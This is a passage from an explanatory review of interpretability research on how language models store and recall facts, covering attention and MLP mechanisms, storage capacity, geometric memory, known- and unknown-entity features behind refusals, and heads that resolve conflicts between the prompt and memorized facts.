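| Relation heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers at "of" | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The subject heads score Italy and Rome equally, the relation heads score Italy and Spain equally, and the MLP layers give Spain the highest score. Only Italy gets support from every row. If these were the only three tokens, softmax would turn the totals into probabilities of 84% for Italy, 11% for Spain and 4% for Rome. Without the mixed heads, the totals would be 4, 2 and 3, and Italy would still be the most likely answer at 67%. This is one reason removing a component that contributes to an answer often doesn't change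 it.

Chughtai and colleagues speculate that training produces several mechanisms, rather than one that finds the answer directly, because several shallow circuits are easier to build than one deep one. They compare the problem to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A network could memorize the multiples of 6, or it could add 1 if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5. The result is positive only when the number passes both tests, so it is 0.5 for 12 but −0.5 for 4 and for 9.

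The additive account changes the third step of the earlier one. Subject heads extract attributes without using the relation to choose among them, and much of the selection happens when the components' outputs are added together. To test whether relation heads work independently of the subject, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top few relation heads with outputs from other prompts, and the model performed no worse on average. The rest of the evidence is less direct, because the decomposition counts only what a component adds directly to the logits and misses its influence on later components. The dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the division between subject and relation heads may be less clear there.

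This circuit also works in only one direction. It turns "Colosseum" into "Italy", but strengthening it doesn't help the model get from "Italy" to "Colosseum". Chughtai and colleagues think this partly explains the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Their evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with the finding that facts edited with ROME don't carry over to the reversed statement.

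### Athletes and their sports

Neither account explains how the early MLP layers produce the information they add to the subject's vector. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain this step for one narrow kind of fact, which sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom Pythia-2.8B gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about golf, to get the model to name a sport without biasing it towards any of the three.

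An athlete's name is a good test of lookup because a first name or a surname rarely determines the sport alone. The model has to combine "Tim" and "Duncan" before it can retrieve "basketball". The team reduced this process to three stages:

1. The input vectors and the first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The next five MLP layers, numbers 2 to 6 counting from zero, turn the combined name into a vector that contains the sport.
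3. Attention heads in higher layers, chiefly head 20 in layer 16, read out the sport by a linear map.

The team tested each stage by replacing the model's computation with something simpler. For the readout, they multiplied the weights of head 20 by the output vectors for the three sports, which gave a linear classifier that needed no training. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this classifier lowered accuracy from 100%, a figure that only reflects how they chose the athletes, to 98%. The classifier was already about 90% accurate at layer 6, and it still worked fairly well when the model saw only the athlete's name. The model therefore looks up the sport when it reads the name, whether or not the prompt asks about sport.

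For the lookup, they replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 upwards with averages. With this change and the rest of the prompt removed, the classifier still reached 94% with enough MLP layers, or 85% if they stopped at layer 6. For two-token names, the first stage also became almost trivial. It amounts to adding one stored vector for the first name to another for the surname. These vectors depend on position, so "Duncan" has a different vector as a first name than as a surname.

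That left a stack of five MLP layers that takes in the sum of two name vectors and outputs a vector from which the sport can be read. The team tried to explain how individual neurons do this and, by its own assessment, mostly failed. It ruled out some simple hypotheses but didn't find a satisfactory replacement.

The difficulty is probably that a lookup table has no meaningful intermediate results. When a network adds two numbers, researchers can look for a carry. But nothing about "Tim" and "Duncan" implies basketball, so there is no partial answer to find between the name and the sport. The team also expected the model to store these facts in superposition, representing more features than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in many features. An athlete would then correspond to a pattern over many shared neurons, none of which means much on its own. The experiments establish which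 layers perform the lookup, at least for this filtered set of athletes and three sports. The filter may have let in some athletes whose sport the model guessed, although the 50% threshold reduces that risk.

### Relations as linear maps

The final readout in this study was simple because any attention head, once its attention weights are fixed, only multiplies the subject's vector by fixed matrices. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether the model's whole computation from the subject's enriched vector to its answer might be nearly as simple.

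Let s be the subject's vector in some middle layer, and let F(s) be the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. F includes all the attention and MLP layers in between. Near an example subject s₀, calculus gives the approximation

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in s changes F(s). Multiplying out gives

F(s) ≈ Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

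which is an affine map: a matrix times s, plus a constant. The researchers computed J and the bracketed constant for eight example subjects and averaged them to get one matrix W and one constant b per relation. They also multiplied W by a number β greater than 1, because the model normalizes its vectors along the way and the raw estimate made changes in s count for too little. The final approximation is

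F(s) ≈ βWs + b

If a relation works this way, a map built from eight musicians and their instruments should give the model's answer for any other musician. The researchers call the rate of agreement faithfulness. They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model completed correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. The same method did much worse on the subject's input vector, so the early layers' enrichment is necessary. For some relations, including the chief executive of a company, the map often disagreed with the model even though the model answered correctly.

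To test whether the model really computes something like this map, the researchers ran it in reverse. If o is the final vector for "trumpet" and o′ the one for "guitar", then

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

should be the change to Miles Davis's vector that makes the model say he plays the guitar. (In practice they used an approximate inverse and took β = 1.) They report that such changes can control the model's output, which is causal evidence that the map captures part of the real computation.

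Hernandez and colleagues took the failure of linear maps on some relations as a sign that the model computes those relations nonlinearly. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give more weight to what the subject's vector contains. They studied OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model with 7 billion parameters. A linear map agreed with the model on 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers.

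The researchers put each subject into the prompt "{} is known for", which doesn't mention the relation, and used a variant of the Jacobian lens to estimate which words the model was ready to produce about it. Then they checked how highly this ranked the model's answer to the actual question, such as the name of the capital. Across 28 relations, the resulting score had a correlation of 0.74 with how faithful the linear map was. The model apparently associates countries strongly with their capitals, but usually doesn't associate people as strongly with their fathers. When it wrote freely about each subject, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time.

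The number of possible answers also affects how well a linear map does. It does better than the score predicts on the gender associated with a name, where there are only two options, and worse on fathers, mothers and chief executives, where there are hundreds. These tests compare only the first token of the answer, which can overstate a map's success. When the task was to name a person's university, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map could match that token without identifying any university.

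This explanation and the nonlinear one are compatible. If the subject's vector contains only a faint trace of the chief executive's name, later layers may need more computation to recover it, and that computation could well be nonlinear. Prominence correlates with linearity, but Rohweder and colleagues didn't test whether making an attribute more prominent makes its relation more linear.

### Copying the subject to the end of the prompt

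In all these accounts, the model looks up attributes at the subject's position and then moves them. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that the model instead moves the subject's name to the end of the prompt first and looks up the answer there. Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is".

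Decoding the vector at the last token layer by layer showed "France" becoming prominent at layer 9 and "Paris" overtaking it at layer 10. Two attention heads, one in each of these layers, attended mainly to the country's name and copied it to the last token's position. The MLP in layer 10 then appeared to convert the country into its capital, as if applying a function to an argument.

To examine this conversion, they approximated the MLP's output as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs plus a constant vector. In the plane containing the output vectors for the country and the capital, the constant pointed almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. But the constant is the same for every country in the test, so it can lower the scores of countries and raise those of capitals in general, but it can't choose Paris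 for France and Rome for Italy. The experiments suggest that this choice comes from the copying head in layer 9, which also produced correct capitals among its top tokens. On this reading, the result is closer to the additive account than to one MLP layer applying a function.

The mechanism also varies between models. In OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, one MLP layer shifted the prediction on a prompt about England from "England" towards "not" instead of towards "London".

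### The last layer lowers the answer's probability

In GPT-2 small, the probability of the capital fell sharply in the last layers, after the model had identified it. Lv and colleagues found two causes in the final layer. Most of its attention heads attended to the first token of the prompt, and some copied common tokens such as "and", "a" and the full stop from it. The final MLP then moved the vector towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often they occur in ordinary text.

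The researchers undid much of this by stopping the final layer's heads from attending to anything except the last token, then subtracting the constant part of the final MLP's output. Together, these changes raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%.

Their explanation is that the final layer protects the model against confident mistakes. During training, the penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "not", the penalty is 6.9 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1%, but 3.0 if the model gave it 5%. It therefore makes sense to keep some probability on common words. "Suppressing the correct answer" is a slightly misleading description, because "The capital of France is" can also continue with "not", "a" or "located". The final drop became smaller when the researchers put one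 or two completed examples before the prompt to make it clear that a city's name should follow.

Lv and colleagues' results are mixed, although they call the mechanism universal. In Llama-2-7B, the final layer's attention heads raised the correct answer's probability, and only the MLP lowered it. They could test the average-token explanation only in the GPT-2 family, because they had no word frequencies from the other models' training data. They describe that part as anecdotal. Further training can also change the model's final confidence. The chat version of Llama-2-7B gave the capital an average probability of 76.60%, compared with 29.11% for the original.

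Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a lower probability for "Paris" changes the answer only if another token becomes more probable than "Paris". The experiment measured probabilities and did not count how many answers the changes corrected.

### Questions with several right answers

So far each question has had one right answer. A model asked for three Chinese cities has to retrieve several answers and avoid repeating itself. It might retrieve a different city each time, or retrieve all the answers each time and rule out those it has already given. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found evidence for the second method in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

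They asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept the cases in which all three answers were correct. Llama's answers met this standard for 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists, partly because each answer had to exactly match an entry in an incomplete list. They then decoded the outputs of attention and MLP layers at the last token before each answer.

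In the middle layers, attention mostly copied the subject, such as "China". From the middle to the later layers, the MLPs raised all three answers the model would eventually give, including any it had already written. From about layer 28, attention lowered the answers already written, and the MLPs strengthened this effect. Before the second answer, for example, "Beijing" and "Shanghai" both rise, and then "Beijing" falls. The researchers describe this as promoting all possible answers, but they measured only the three that the model went on to give.

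When they used attention knockout to stop the last token from attending to the subject, the MLPs raised the answers less. So in these models the MLPs at the end of the prompt use information about the particular subject, whereas in Pythia-2.8B they seemed to raise every country alike. This gives some support to the idea that a model can copy the subject and then look up the answer. The route also seems to depend on the relation, since attention itself raised the answers much more clearly for a country's cities than for songs or films.

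Cutting attention to the earlier answers weakened the suppression of those answers, as expected, but it also reduced the MLPs' support for new ones. So an earlier answer like "Beijing" both lowers its own chance of appearing again and helps the model retrieve "Shanghai".

Yan and Jia used only one prompt template per model and dataset, and their decoding method is less reliable in early layers. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an MLP layer retrieves an answer from its own weights or amplifies one that an earlier layer added. This uncertainty also affects the disagreement about where recall happens, because an MLP layer that raises the score of "Shanghai" at the end of the prompt could be doing either.

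## How many facts the weights can hold, and in what form

Nobody has a full list of the facts that GPT-2 XL or Llama has learned, so experiments on these models can't show how much their weights can hold. Researchers instead invent random facts, train a model on them from scratch, and find the largest set it can learn. Because the facts are random, the model can't infer one from another and has to store them all.

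Researchers often measure capacity in bits. If a fact has 1,024 equally likely answers, storing it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter, so this fact would take five parameters. By the same estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that capacity grows linearly with model size, in models of up to 0.5 billion parameters. But capacity levelled off only after about 1,000 passes through the data, so a model trained on each fact only a few times may store much less than its maximum.

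These measurements don't show what form the facts take. In one account, the weight matrices work as a lookup table and the subjects' vectors are just labels. In the other, training arranges the vectors so that they contain the facts themselves.

### A memory made of outer products

The simplest lookup table is a single matrix. To store a fact with key vector k and value vector v, multiply v as a column by k as a row. The result, v kᵀ, is called their outer product. ROME's edit adds one matrix of this kind to a layer. An associative memory is a sum of them, one per fact:

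W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

To recall fact i, multiply W by its key:

W kᵢ = vᵢ (kᵢ · kᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ)

If every key has length 1, the first term is exactly the right value. The rest is interference from the other facts, each of which adds its value in proportion to how much its key overlaps with kᵢ.

Suppose the first number in the output is the score for "Seattle" and the second is the score for "Paris", so the two values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let the Space Needle's key be (0.6, 0.8) and the Eiffel Tower's key be (0.8, −0.6). These keys are orthogonal, because their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The memory is

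W = [0.6 0.8; 0.8 −0.6]

and the Space Needle's key gives

W (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36 + 0.64, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0)

so recall is exact. Now change the Eiffel Tower's key to (1, 0), which has an overlap of 0.6 with the Space Needle's:

W = [0.6 0.8; 1 0]

W (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0.6)

Part of the Eiffel Tower's fact is mixed into the answer, but "Seattle" still has the highest score. Adding a third fact can change that. If we store the Louvre with the key (0, 1) and the value for "Paris", its key has an overlap of 0.8 with the Space Needle's. The score for "Paris" then rises to 1.4, and the memory returns "Paris" for the Space Needle.

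Orthogonal keys avoid this problem, but there can be only d of them in d dimensions. For vectors of 1,600 numbers, as in GPT-2 XL, one square matrix could hold only 1,600 facts, although it has 2.56 million entries. Allowing slight overlaps between keys raises this limit. Two random vectors of length 1 typically have an overlap of about 1/√d. During recall, a typical unrelated fact therefore adds an error of about 1/d to the score of a wrong answer, with one factor of 1/√d from the keys and another from the values. These errors have random signs and mostly cancel, so N of them add up to about √N/d. That total stays below the right answer's score of 1 until N approaches d², the number of entries in the matrix.

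### Capacity in proportion to parameters

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, a d × d matrix can store d² facts, and an MLP layer with m neurons, which has 2md weights, can store about md. Both results assume that the key and value vectors are random and fixed. The matrix result also requires a different value for every key. When many keys share an answer, their errors add up on that answer, as they did on "Paris", and the capacity can fall to about d.

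The researchers then considered a one-layer transformer. Its prompt contains one subject and one relation among irrelevant tokens, and it must give the answer for that pair. With S subjects and R relations, there are SR facts. They proved that such a transformer can get all of them right if either its attention weights or its MLP weights number roughly SR, again up to logarithmic factors. Attention must also be large enough to pick out the subject and the relation from the other tokens.

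When the MLP stores the facts, attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. When attention stores them, it maps the subject to a sum of all its attributes and the relation to a sum of all its possible answers. The right answer scores highest because it is the only one in both sums. This holds because the theorem assumes that different relations never share an answer. "Born in" and "died in" break that assumption, so for someone born in Vienna who died in Paris, both cities would appear in both sums. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar additive mechanism in Pythia-2.8B.

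Nichani and colleagues also trained small transformers of many shapes and found that the number of facts the models could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew linearly with total parameter count. Extra attention weights could make up for a smaller MLP, so capacity alone gives no reason to expect facts in MLP layers rather than in attention. This is consistent with evidence that some of GPT-2 XL's attention heads store facts. A separate proof shows that any other method could do better by at most logarithmic factors. But the theorems only show that suitable weights exist, and the researchers leave open whether large models use anything similar.

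### MLPs built to store facts

The guaranteed capacity of the MLP in these proofs still falls short of the theoretical optimum, by a factor of up to log¹¹ F for F facts. The capacity of trained language models, by contrast, seems to grow at the optimal rate. A group at Stanford tried to close this gap by calculating an MLP's weights directly instead of training it.

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build a fact-storing MLP with two stages. An encoder maps each key to a short code, and a single matrix expands the code into the output. For F facts, the code can be as short as about log F numbers, because the output only has to give the right value the highest score, not reproduce it. For well-separated value vectors, the construction needs on the order of F log F parameters, which matches the theoretical minimum. In tests, it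 used 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the construction of Nichani and colleagues.

The best output for an answer can be very different from that answer's own vector. If "Rome" is (1, 0) and "Paris" is (2, 0), an output of (1, 0) gives Rome a score of 1 and Paris a score of 2. An output of (−1, 0) gives them −1 and −2, so Rome scores higher. Dugan and colleagues defined decodability, a measure of how easily the best possible outputs can separate the answers. It predicted the size of MLP needed with an R² above 97%, both for their construction and for MLPs trained by gradient descent.

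A transformer also has to be able to use the stored facts. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and freeze some attention matrices, among other changes, to stop a one-layer transformer from bypassing the MLP or memorizing the facts elsewhere. The transformer then recalled over 99% of the facts. They also found that spreading the value vectors apart let the MLP store more facts but made its output more sensitive to small changes in the input, and transformers that used such an MLP were harder to train.

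Sensitivity matters because attention doesn't deliver a perfectly clean key. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's score. An MLP by itself recalls every fact as soon as all its margins are above zero, but a transformer using it remained less accurate until the smallest margin was clearly positive. The best version of the paper's new construction needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues, but 6 to 10 times more than an MLP trained by gradient descent.

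A "Hebbian memory" is a memory made of outer products. The claim in the title rests on an algebraic identity. Given enough varied examples, any MLP equals an outer-product memory over its neurons' activities, after correcting for correlations between those activities. The identity holds whatever the MLP computes, so it isn't evidence that training stores facts this way.

Garcia and colleagues also edited facts by replacing the whole MLP with one that stored a corrected set. They changed 10% of a set of invented facts about books and their authors. Their method scored 0.999 on a measure that combines successful edits with a lack of side effects, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best existing method they tested. Editing was easier here than in a pretrained model, because the transformer had only one layer and had learned from the start to get its facts from a replaceable MLP.

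### Facts in the arrangement of vectors

These constructions treat the subjects' vectors as given, but ordinary training adjusts the vectors too. In the geometric account of Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, the positions of the vectors come to encode the facts. If Φ(u) is the vector for item u, the simplest forms of the two accounts give v the following score after u:

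Lookup: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

Geometric: Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

Suppose the training data pairs A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A lookup table with orthogonal labels gives A and C a score of zero. A geometric memory might put A at (1, 0), B at (0.8, 0.6) and C at (0.28, 0.96). Each trained pair then scores 0.8, while A and C score 0.28.

To find out which form models learn, Noroozizadeh and colleagues made transformers memorize a graph of many separate paths leading out from one central node. Given the last node of a path, the model had to name the first node after the centre. A model using a lookup table would have to trace the path back link by link in a single forward pass, and the researchers argue that this procedure would be very hard to learn by gradient descent from the final answers alone. Yet in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models were up to 100% accurate on paths they had seen only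 as separate links. The vectors for the first and last nodes of each path had moved closer together, so the model could find the first node by similarity. The vectors moved closer even when the researchers trained a model only on single links.

A shortage of space doesn't explain this result, because the same kinds of model could still memorize small graphs as lookup tables when their vectors were frozen. The lookup table also formed sooner. In one small example it took 2 training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open why training then produces the second form. They accept that the lookup account is enough for unconnected facts. Their evidence comes from symbolic graphs rather than language.

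*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to facts with subjects and relations. Each subject's vector is a sum of vectors for its attributes, and the MLP is a general selector that picks out the attribute for the given relation. The paper proves that, for N subjects and R relations, vectors of about R log N numbers are enough, with an MLP of similar width. Since there are N such vectors, the model still needs about NR log N numbers in total, but most of them are now in the embedding table instead of the MLP.

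They tested this on one-layer transformers with 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Each relation matched the subjects at random with answers from one shared list, so the task dropped the earlier assumption that relations never share answers. For comparison, they trained models whose subject vectors stayed frozen at random values, which forces the other weights to store the facts:

| Measurement | Frozen vectors | Learned vectors |
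|---|---|---|
| Vector length needed for 16 relations | 512 | 128 |
| Growth of the required length with N | As a power of N | As log N |
| Reading attributes from the subject's input vector with a linear map | Chance level | Nearly perfect |
| Errors that give another attribute of the right subject, at about 57% accuracy | 39% | 84% |

The last row shows a difference of degree, because random errors would be of this kind only 0.37% of the time. A stronger test was to freeze the trained model, invent new facts and calculate new subject vectors to encode them. The frozen MLP answered many of the new questions correctly, which an MLP that had memorized the old facts should fail to do. This is good causal evidence that it worked as a selector.

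The evidence from pretrained models is much weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, to predict an attribute from the vector at the subject's last token. In three of these models, they also tested the probes on Wikipedia facts that the model knew. In the best layer, the probe ranked the first token of the right answer above every other token in the vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The best layers were usually between half and four-fifths of the way through the network, and the input vectors contained a weaker signal.

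These results don't distinguish between the two accounts. If early MLP layers look up attributes and add them to the subject's vector, as Geva and colleagues proposed, the attributes should also be readable in the middle layers. And "Tim Duncan" spans several tokens, so no single row of the embedding table could hold his sport. In a pretrained model, the lower layers could well use a lookup to build a vector, and the higher layers could then select from it.

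### How recall develops during training

Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model, trained with many more subjects than relations, first learns to use only the relation. At this stage, when asked for the capital of France, it gives a random capital. In an experiment with eight possible answers per relation, the loss stayed for a while at ln 8 ≈ 2.08, which is the loss from guessing among the eight. It fell towards zero only when the model began to use the subject.

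*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a similar plateau in models learning facts about individuals. The researchers restarted training from scratch but supplied attention patterns from various stages of an earlier run. The results suggest that during the plateau, before recall improves, attention learns to retrieve information from the person's name. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports a compatible order in existing models trained on new facts. "Mover heads", which carry information about the subject to the end of the prompt, grew from almost none, while the share of relation heads fell.

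Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, traced which attention heads and MLP layers contributed to 160 facts in 40 snapshots from OLMo-7B's full-scale training run and in the finished model. Accuracy first reached 80% after about 104 billion tokens for locations and about 293 billion for people's names. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed only to particular answers changed the most. The overlap in this group between the last snapshot and the finished model was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. However, the last snapshot came at 838 billion tokens and training ended at 2.7 trillion, so more than two-thirds of the run separated the two.

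Induction heads change too, so turnover among heads isn't specific to factual recall. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the first induction heads to appear with the final ones in three models of around a billion parameters and found overlaps of 0.29 to 0.33. In one of the three models, the overlap was low only because new heads joined the original ones.

MLP layers changed roles much less than attention heads did in OLMo-7B, and most contributed to predictions of every kind throughout training. But Hakimi and colleagues compared 1,024 heads with 32 whole MLP layers, each containing thousands of neurons, and used a threshold of 0.10 for assigning a role to a head and 0.90 for an MLP layer. They acknowledge that these choices may make the MLP layers look more general and stable than they are. Individual neurons could change roles many times without changing their layer's classification,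 and the study didn't examine neurons separately. It also traced contributions without using activation patching to test whether they caused the answers.

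## Recall when the name is unknown or the prompt contradicts memory

Most experiments on recall use facts that the model completes correctly, in prompts that don't suggest another answer. Two common situations don't meet these conditions. A user may ask about a person the model has learned nothing about, so there is no fact to retrieve. Or the prompt may state something false just before the question, and the model can copy it or answer from memory. Researchers have found features and attention heads that affect the model's response in each situation, though the results vary a lot between models.

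### Features for known and unknown names

If a user asks the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, when the player Wilson Brown was born, it replies that it doesn't have access to that information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal signal behind this kind of refusal. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and prompted the model for facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

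The researchers then split the vector at the last token of each name into sparse features. For each feature they calculated

separation score = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that mark unknown names. To find a general feature of each kind, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. The best features were in the middle layers, starting around layer 9 of 26. The chosen "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

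To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat model. If x is the vector in the residual stream and d is the feature's direction, steering replaces x with

x + αd

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. The added vector was about twice as long as x, which is a large change. For each type of name, they asked 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, which greatly reduced refusals.

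Steering with the "known" feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it described as a baseball player born on 1 August 1994. But the small average effect means this example isn't typical. The counts also cover only unknown names. For a famous name, the paper gives the example of LeBron James. The model declined to say where he was born after the researchers added the "unknown" feature.

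The features came from the base model, which had no chat training, yet they changed refusals in the chat model. Chat training seems to have reused an existing signal. The signal also affects recall. In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 extract attributes from the subject's vector and attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature at the name reduced this attention even for known names. The steering effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

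When the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it favored "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. A model can therefore have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar without reporting it accurately.

Recognizing a name also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Ferrando and colleagues separately studied questions that an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had answered instead of refusing. They found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the feature is active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown".

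### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude declines to answer by default. Its researchers inferred this from attribution graphs they built for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested it with the name Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognize. When Haiku continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", a reasonable continuation because a sport nearly always follows "plays the sport of" in training text. When a user asked which sport he plays, Haiku apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him.

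The graphs suggest the following circuit:

1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features.
2. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, strengthen this group.
3. If the model recognizes the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features.

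The third step switches off the refusal for Michael Jordan, and the model answers "Basketball". The refusal stays on for Batkin and outweighs the features that push the model to name a sport.

A name can be familiar enough to trigger the third step even when the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan.

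Even weak recognition can be enough to make the model guess instead of refusing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that refusing has a default score of 3, the model's best guess scores 1, and recognizing a name lowers the score for refusing. Batkin's name doesn't lower it, so the model refuses. If Karpathy's name lowers it by 2.5, to 0.5, the model gives its guess, even though the guess is no better supported than before.

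Anthropic's researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical". Strongly suppressing them in the Karpathy prompt eventually produced a refusal. These results support the account, but they come from a few prompts and don't provide a success rate. The changes also had to be large relative to the features' normal activity, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan.

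The "known" features gave more control in Haiku, whereas in Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" feature had a strong effect and adding the "known" feature had a weak one. The two studies used different tools and steering strengths, so this contrast may not reflect a real difference between the models. Even so, it means that neither circuit is yet a reliable guide to how other models refuse.

### When the prompt gives a false answer

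A prompt that contradicts a memorized fact gives the model two possible answers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals. Pythia-1.4B gave the memorized capital 43% of the time and the false one 26% of the time.

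The model was more likely to answer from memory if the country appeared often in its training data. It was also less likely to copy the false capital if that city appeared often, so it copied "Beijing" less often than "Palikir", the capital of Micronesia. Among models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones answered from memory more often.

Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the model's 384 attention heads directly raised the logit of "Warsaw" relative to "London". Head 7 in layer 15 favoured the memorized capital. They then multiplied that head's value vectors by −0.7, the factor that had worked best on a small sample, which reversed the head's contribution. Across all the prompts, this raised the share of answers giving the false capital from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share giving the memorized one from 43% to 4%.

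Pushing the model towards its memory was much harder. Strengthening the same head raised the memorized share only to 50%. This makes sense if several components contribute to recall, since reversing one can spoil the result but strengthening it can't replace the rest. The head also seems to be specific to geography. The words it promotes most are largely place names, and the same change failed on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact. There it mostly produced more invalid answers.

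### Heads that lower the copied word

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied this broader dataset. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts. The researchers treated "Google" as the right answer because the prompt is a request to accept a new definition, so whether copying counts as a mistake depends on what the user wants.

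The two answers began to separate after about the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to the gap than the MLP layers did. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and heads 0 and 10 in layer 10 did much of the copying (counting both layers and heads from zero). Two other heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, worked against the copying and together accounted for about 70% of all the direct contributions that favoured the true answer.

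Like the copying heads, these two heads attend mainly to "Google", but they lower its logit rather than retrieve "Apple". Removing both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied each head's attention weight from the last token to "Google" by 5, and the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. The multiplication comes after softmax, so a weight of 0.3 becomes 1.5, while a normal head's weights add up to 1. The experiment shows that these heads can decide the answer when their attention is stronger than the model could ever produce by itself.

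Suppressing the copied word produces the true answer only if the model already ranks that answer highly, because lowering one logit raises the probability of every other word by the same factor. Suppose "Google" has a logit of 15, "Apple" 14 and "the" 13. If the heads lower "Google" by 2, to 13, "Apple" becomes the top word. But if the model only weakly recalls who made the iPhone and "Apple" has a logit of 12.5, the same change leaves "Apple" behind both "Google" and "the".

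### What the replications changed

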